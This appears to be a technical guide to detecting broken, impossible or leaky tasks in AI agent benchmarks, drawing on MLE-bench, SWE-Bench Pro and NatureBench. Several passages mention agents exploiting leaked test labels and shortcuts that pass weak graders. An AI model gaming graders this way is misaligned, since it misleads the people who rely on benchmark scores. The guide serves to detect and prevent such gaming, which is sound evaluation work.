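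Builders who can't retrain every submission can retrain those on which a claim depends, such as the ones that appear to beat the reference. They should publish the new scores beside the original ones, because if they replaced only the top scores, a retrained submission could fall below one that wasn't retrained and whose score was still inflated by luck.

Even a bias that looks small matters, because averaging over many tasks reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that favours the agent on every task. The bias also raises the scores of agents that run more experiments. In the invented task, an agent that tries 100 equally good versions would score 0.08 higher on the anchored scale than one that tries five.

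### Scoring the reference by the same rule

The reference's loss of 3.40 is an average over several runs. If an agent finds an equally good solution and submits the best of 20 runs, its expected loss is 3.379 and its anchored score is (3.379 − 3.60) / (3.40 − 3.60), or 1.10, so it appears to have beaten the reference by a tenth of the scale. If the builders instead use the reference's best run as the anchor and retrain the agent's submission, the agent's score will tend to be too low, as in the earlier example of a lucky seed.

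Comparing the submission's best score with the reference's best score would require the same number of runs from each, and it would still favor the noisier solution. If their averages were equal but the submission's standard deviation were twice the reference's, the submission's best of 20 runs would lead the reference's by 0.021. Comparing averages avoids both problems.

The reference's author has usually tried many versions too, and the score that led them to stop is likely to be lucky. The builders should discard that score and calculate the anchor only from runs made after the author has finished changing the script.

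When the goal of a task is the best possible model, an agent may legitimately train 20 models and submit one. The grader should then test that model on hidden data without retraining it. For a fair anchor, the builders would have to train the reference 20 times, choose one model using the same validation data, and repeat the procedure several times to get an average. At one GPU-hour per run, five repeats would take 100 GPU-hours, compared with five GPU-hours for an anchor averaged over five single runs.

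## Finding broken and impossible tasks before release

Suppose three agents attempt the invented task before release and none improves on the starting loss of 3.60. The task may be hard, the training text may be incomplete, or the grader may reject every model the agents submit. The builders could probably tell which from the logs, but only after paying for three attempts. Comparing the training files with a stored list would have revealed missing text in seconds.

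### Where the faults lie

The table lists six faults the invented task could have, the check that takes the least work for each, and whether the reference solution could pass despite the fault.

| Fault | Cheapest check | Can the reference solution still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the training text is missing | Compare file sizes and checksums with a stored list | Yes, if its author kept a complete copy |
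| The training files include the grader's text | Search the agent's files for passages from the hidden text | Yes |
| A package has vanished from its download site, so the container no longer builds | Rebuild the container on a clean machine | Yes, in a saved copy of the old container |
| The instructions allow any model format, but the grader loads only one | List what the grader requires and look for each item in the instructions | Yes, if it uses that format |
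| The target is 3.20, which no script reaches in an hour | Run the reference solution under the agent's limits | No |
| The anchors are 0.02 apart, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0112 | Divide the distance between the anchors by the standard deviation | Yes, in many runs |

Only the unreachable target is certain to make the reference solution fail. The last check needs no new runs if the builders have already measured the noise. Here the distance is 1.8 standard deviations, too small for reliable scores.

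### Missing data and leaked answers in MLE-bench

MLE-bench shows how easily data faults arise. Kaggle doesn't publish the test answers for its competitions, so the benchmark's builders wrote a script for each competition to split the public training data into new training and test sets. Some of these scripts put the wrong files in the agent's folder. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares agent software on 30 of the 75 competitions, and marks four of them as possibly impossible or open to cheating.

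In champs-scalar-coupling, the agent predicts how strongly pairs of atoms in a molecule interact. Kaggle gave competitors the three-dimensional structure of every molecule, but the script kept only the structures of the training molecules. An agent can still get a score, but it lacks the information that the winning methods relied on.

The other three competitions leak their answers. In hubmap-kidney-segmentation, the agent outlines small structures in kidney images, and the script copied files with the correct outlines into the test folder. In smartphone-decimeter-2022, which is about locating a phone, the script deleted the file of true positions but left the log from which those positions had been calculated. In multi-modal-gesture-recognition, the script used an unchanged archive of labelled training data as the test set, so every test sample included its label.

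A reference solution could have exposed the missing structures if it needed them. It would not have exposed the leaks, because a legitimate solution does not use leaked answers and scores the same with or without them. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed each script with a short change and added automatic checks to two of them. One check counts the annotation files in the kidney test folder, and the other opens the finished gesture archive and confirms that every label field is empty. Each check would have caught the fault in its task when the builders first prepared the data.

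*MLE-Bench* lists these four competitions and seven others as having known issues. In random-acts-of-pizza, the agent predicts whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and one field names the person who sent the pizza. Builders can find such a field by training a simple model on each column separately and inspecting any column that predicts the answer almost perfectly. A speech competition has the wrong range of labels in its test set, and some speakers appear in both the training and the test data. One competition's files don't match their checksums, and another's sample submission lacks some columns. In the remaining three, the top and median scores on the human leaderboard hardly differ, so a small change in score can decide whether an agent wins a medal.

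The maintainers have postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would invalidate the existing leaderboard. They ask new entrants to include the faulty competitions in their scores. An agent that exploited all four leaks could raise its share of medals by up to 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points. The maintainers mark an entry for known leakage when its authors report that their agent used leaked labels. The two highest entries have this mark, and the second leads the unmarked third entry by only 1.3 points.

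### Faults that a passing reference solution cannot reveal

Ordinary software tasks can have many faults even when every task has a reference solution. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent changes the code of an existing project, and hidden tests check the result. The reference solution is the change that the project's developers made. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, without changing any of the reference solutions. Together, the repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the public set.

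In 223 of the 391 repaired tasks, the team changed only files used for grading, often so that the grader would run just the relevant tests instead of all of the project's tests. In another 15, they reworded instructions that had no real fault. The number of repairs therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the tasks gave wrong grades. Dan and colleagues also cite an estimate by OpenAI that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

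Many of the more serious faults were in the instructions. In 141 tasks, the hidden tests required something that the instructions never mentioned. One task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. Under the instructions, the program should use the folder's name if it can't read an application's name. Two agents followed this rule and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", because the reference solution removes the ending. Running the reference solution would not reveal this fault, since that solution passes the test.

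Such faults can make an easy task look impossible. The engineers repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, including 18 that every earlier agent configuration had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15.

Another 34 tasks had tests that were too weak. One required a cache, a store that saves results for later use, and a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. A reference solution can't reveal this fault because it passes both good tests and weak ones. To find it, builders have to submit something that deserves a low score and see whether it gets one. For an image classification task, they could submit the most common category for every image.

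The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a similar pair of checks for the command-line tasks used to train its Beam model. A script with the reference solution had to earn full marks in five out of five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. The company calls the reference check "necessary but not sufficient", because the script may not follow the paths an agent would take and can hide problems in the environment. For example, a script that writes out a finished program never needs the tools an agent would use to test its program.

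To find faults in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues first had a language model compare each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without running any code. A human auditor reviewed its findings, and this step flagged 161 tasks. They then ran four agent configurations on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure, which flagged 39 more. The first step was cheaper but missed about a fifth of the 200 flagged tasks.

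Neither method was reliable enough to delete tasks automatically. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review and rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. When they changed a task's instructions in response to a flag, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text. This engineer had seen neither the old version nor the reference solution. The team kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

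### How 160 tasks became 90

*NatureBench* used both automated checks and agents to find faults in its tasks, which come from published papers. Each task went through 36 automated checks before any agent attempted it. These checked whether all the files were present and consistent, whether anything visible to the agent revealed the paper's method, and whether the design followed the benchmark's rules. A simple baseline solver then followed the instructions from start to finish and submitted its output to the grader. This was meant to show that a submission made according to the instructions would get a sensible score, even if not a good one. *NatureBench* also reran the relevant checks after each repair and built the container on a physical machine.

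About 160 tasks passed this stage. Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted all of them, and the builders examined its score, its log and the task's files together. They found leaks, missing data and inconsistent graders, and some faults that are hard to see in the files alone. In some tasks, a formula could calculate the answer exactly from the inputs, so there was nothing for a model to learn. In others, a shortcut scored as well as a real solution. The builders repaired the faulty tasks where they could and dropped the rest. They kept tasks on which the agent had simply done badly.

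In the second round, the builders examined attempts by Opus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reproduce the papers' methods. Failures here are easier to interpret than those of agents without the paper, which may have picked a poor method. If an agent follows the published method and still falls far short, the cause may be missing data, a wrong target or too little compute. The builders split each method into parts, such as preprocessing and training, and rated how completely the agent had carried out each one. They then attributed each anomaly to the agent, the resources or the task.

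After people reviewed the results of this second round, the builders dropped 45 tasks and made minor repairs to 17. Some repairs corrected a target that was on a different scale from the grader's scores. Since 90 of the original 160 tasks remained at the end, the first round must have removed about 25.

In total, the builders rejected about 70 tasks, or 44% of those that had passed every automated check. If they had relied on the checks alone, a large share of the benchmark's tasks would have been faulty. The checks were still worth running, because they take few resources and prevent agents from wasting hours on a package that can't run.

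Failure to reproduce a paper's method doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Opus succeeded on 41 of the final 90 tasks when it chose its own method and on 30 when it used the published one, mainly because the published methods often needed heavier training. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest agent tested later, matched or beat the published score on 43 tasks without seeing the papers.

### When no pilot run succeeds

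If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Builders can rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate for which this chance is below 5%. After *k* failures and no success, the highest rate that remains possible is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Failed attempts | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
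| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Three failures therefore don't rule out that an agent usually succeeds, and even 100 leave a small success rate possible. The limit on the success rate applies only to the agent that made the attempts. The attempts also have to be independent, so builders learn little more from ten runs on one misconfigured machine than from a single run.

When an agent fails a task, the probability that the task is impossible depends on how common impossible tasks are and how good the agent is. Suppose 10% of new tasks are impossible, and the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at valid tasks. It will fail all of its first three attempts at a valid task 51% of the time. After three failures, the probability that the task is impossible is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.51), or 18%. After ten failures it is 51%, so the builders still can't tell. If the agent's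 success rate on valid tasks were 5%, ten failures would raise the probability from 10% to only 16%.

Running more attempts soon becomes expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 77 long tasks, at an average cost of about $48 per attempt. Failed attempts by the strongest of these models, GPT-6 Astra, cost $664 on average at list prices, so ten failures on one task would cost about $6,600.

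Running a reference solution is usually far cheaper, and it can settle whether a task is possible. Li and colleagues included a task only if its reference solution earned full marks on every hidden case. On 24 of the 77 tasks, none of the 15 models earned the 95% of marks needed to count as solving the task. Since all 24 have working reference solutions, the most likely explanation is that they are hard. Some could still have unstated requirements like those in SWE-Bench Pro, because only a language model checked that the instructions matched the grader.

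The logs of failed runs can help locate a fault. In the invented task, ten runs that crash with the same error before training begins suggest a fault in the environment. If the agents' own validation losses fall to 3.42 but the grader returns no score, the problem is probably in the submission format or the grader. If the losses level off near 3.55 after the agents have tried many different ideas, the task is probably just difficult. If the losses are still falling when the hour ends, the time limit may be too short.

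Partial scores are useful for the same reason. In Li and colleagues' unsolved runs, each model's average score was higher after three hours than after one, so the agents were still making progress and were not completely blocked. By contrast, three configuration faults had stopped some tasks from producing any score, so every attempt at those tasks would have looked like a failure, however good the work was.

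### Whether to discard what a strong model fails

Reflection discarded any command-line task that a strong model never solved in a fixed number of attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible, but defends the rule as a practical filter. This is reasonable for training, because in reinforcement learning a model learns by comparing successful attempts with unsuccessful ones, so it learns little from a task it never solves, even if the task is valid. Replacing the task may also take less work than investigating it.

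Discarding tasks that a model fails does more harm to a benchmark, because its hardest valid tasks are the ones that will distinguish future agents. Suppose a collection of 100 tasks has 10 that are impossible, 20 hard ones that the model solves in 5% of its attempts, and 70 easier ones that it solves in 50%. If the builders discard every task that the model fails in all of three attempts, they will remove all 10 impossible tasks, but also about 17 of the hard ones and 9 of the easier ones. With ten attempts per task, they would keep almost all the easier tasks but still discard about 12 of the 20 hard ones.

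The filter also favours the model that the builders apply it with, because it keeps tasks that this model can solve and a rival can't, and removes tasks that only the rival can solve. It doesn't catch leaks, which make tasks easier to pass. Reflection looked for leaks separately, with a judge that examined successful attempts and an agent that tried to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. The company removed every task on which that agent succeeded.

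Filtering by success makes more sense when researchers only want to compare methods using models they already have. For some experiments, Brilliantov and colleagues cut their 30 MLE-bench competitions to sets of 14 and 10 by removing those that the weaker Gemma 4 31B solved and those that the stronger Kimi K3 did not solve. If every version of an agent passes or every version fails, the task can't show which version is better. But the smaller sets would be a poor measure of how much better later models are.

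Benchmark builders should inspect a task that models repeatedly fail, rather than delete it automatically. Deleting every unsolved task would have removed the 18 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, although rewriting a sentence or two often repaired such tasks. If the builders can neither find a fault nor produce a working reference solution, they can set the task aside or publish it separately as an open problem.

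### Tasks written by a model

A person who writes a task usually has some idea of how to solve it, but *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes how to produce tasks without a human author. GPT-5 proposes research topics, describes a task for each one and names a suitable dataset. A program then searches Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, for the closest match. GPT-5 also writes the starting code and the grader.

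GPT-5 then attempts its own task once. The pipeline accepts the task if the attempt produces no error and the grader returns a finite number. Otherwise, GPT-5 either repairs its code using the error message or writes new code, and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Of 1,000 topics, 914 had a usable dataset or needed none, and 555 became accepted tasks.

This shows that the files load and the code runs, but a grader can return a finite number while measuring the wrong quantity. If the grader in the invented task measured the loss on the training text, or ranked high losses above low ones, the task would still pass. The test also can't show that anyone can improve on the starting solution, or that the data contain anything to learn. GPT-5 writes the instructions and attempts the task, so it may fill a gap in the instructions with the same assumption it made when writing the grader,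 as a human author would.

Cai and colleagues later ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each accepted task. It consistently beat the starting solution on 175 tasks and sometimes beat it on 185. On 123 tasks it made valid submissions but never beat the starting solution, and on 72 it never made a valid submission. The researchers take this as a sign that the collection includes tasks at and beyond the limit of GPT-5's ability.

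Many of the 72 tasks are more likely to be broken. A valid submission doesn't have to be good, and submitting the starting solution's output should normally be enough. If GPT-5 made 256 independent attempts at one of these tasks, its rate of valid submissions is probably below 1.2%, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Some tasks had fewer completed runs because of timeouts and unstable containers, but those are faults too. The other 123 are harder to judge. Some may be difficult, and in others the starting solution may already be about as good as the data allow.

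Such faults may not matter much for training. Cai and colleagues got their best results by training only on attempts that beat the starting solution, so a task on which no attempt does so adds nothing to the training data. Models trained on the collection also did better on three other benchmarks. But an attempt that beats the starting solution by reading leaked answers would pass this filter, and in a benchmark made from the same 555 tasks, every broken task would count as a failure by the agent.

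A pipeline can avoid part of the problem by building tasks from programs that already work. Li and colleagues made 30 of the tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 from existing scientific and engineering programs. They ran each program with several settings, showed the agent the results for six of them, and asked it to write a program that gives the right results for three hidden settings. The original program serves as the reference solution, so the builders know from the start that correct outputs exist. They still have to check that six examples are enough to work out what the program does.

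### The order of the checks

Builders should run the cheap checks first, because a fault that takes seconds to find can waste every hour of computation that comes after it. For the invented task, a sensible order would be:

1. Check the files (seconds to minutes). Compare them with a stored list, confirm that every test item has its inputs, and search the agent's folder for hidden answers.
2. Rebuild the container on a clean machine and load every package (minutes).
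3. Grade a few fixed submissions (minutes). A saved reference model should get its recorded score, an untrained model a very poor one, and a malformed file an error.
4. Compare the instructions with the grader (up to an hour or so). A language model can make the first list of mismatches, but a person has to decide which are real.
5. Run the reference solution under the agent's limits (one GPU-hour). If it succeeds, run it four more times on other machines and compare the noise with the distance between the anchors.
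6. Run an agent three times and read the logs (three GPU-hours, plus the cost of the model). Check the successful attempts for leaks and shortcuts, and the failed ones for faults in the task.
7. Pay someone who has seen only the agent's files to attempt the task (about a day of skilled work).

A builder with many tasks may be able to afford the last step, the human attempt, only for tasks that no agent solves or whose instructions were heavily edited. If a task trains for a day on eight GPUs, five reference runs take 960 GPU-hours, so the human attempt may cost less than the repeated runs in step 5 and could come before them.

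After repairing a task, the builders should return to the earliest check that the change could affect. After correcting a data file, they need to start again from the first step and remeasure the anchors. If they rewrite the instructions, they need a solver who has never seen the old ones.
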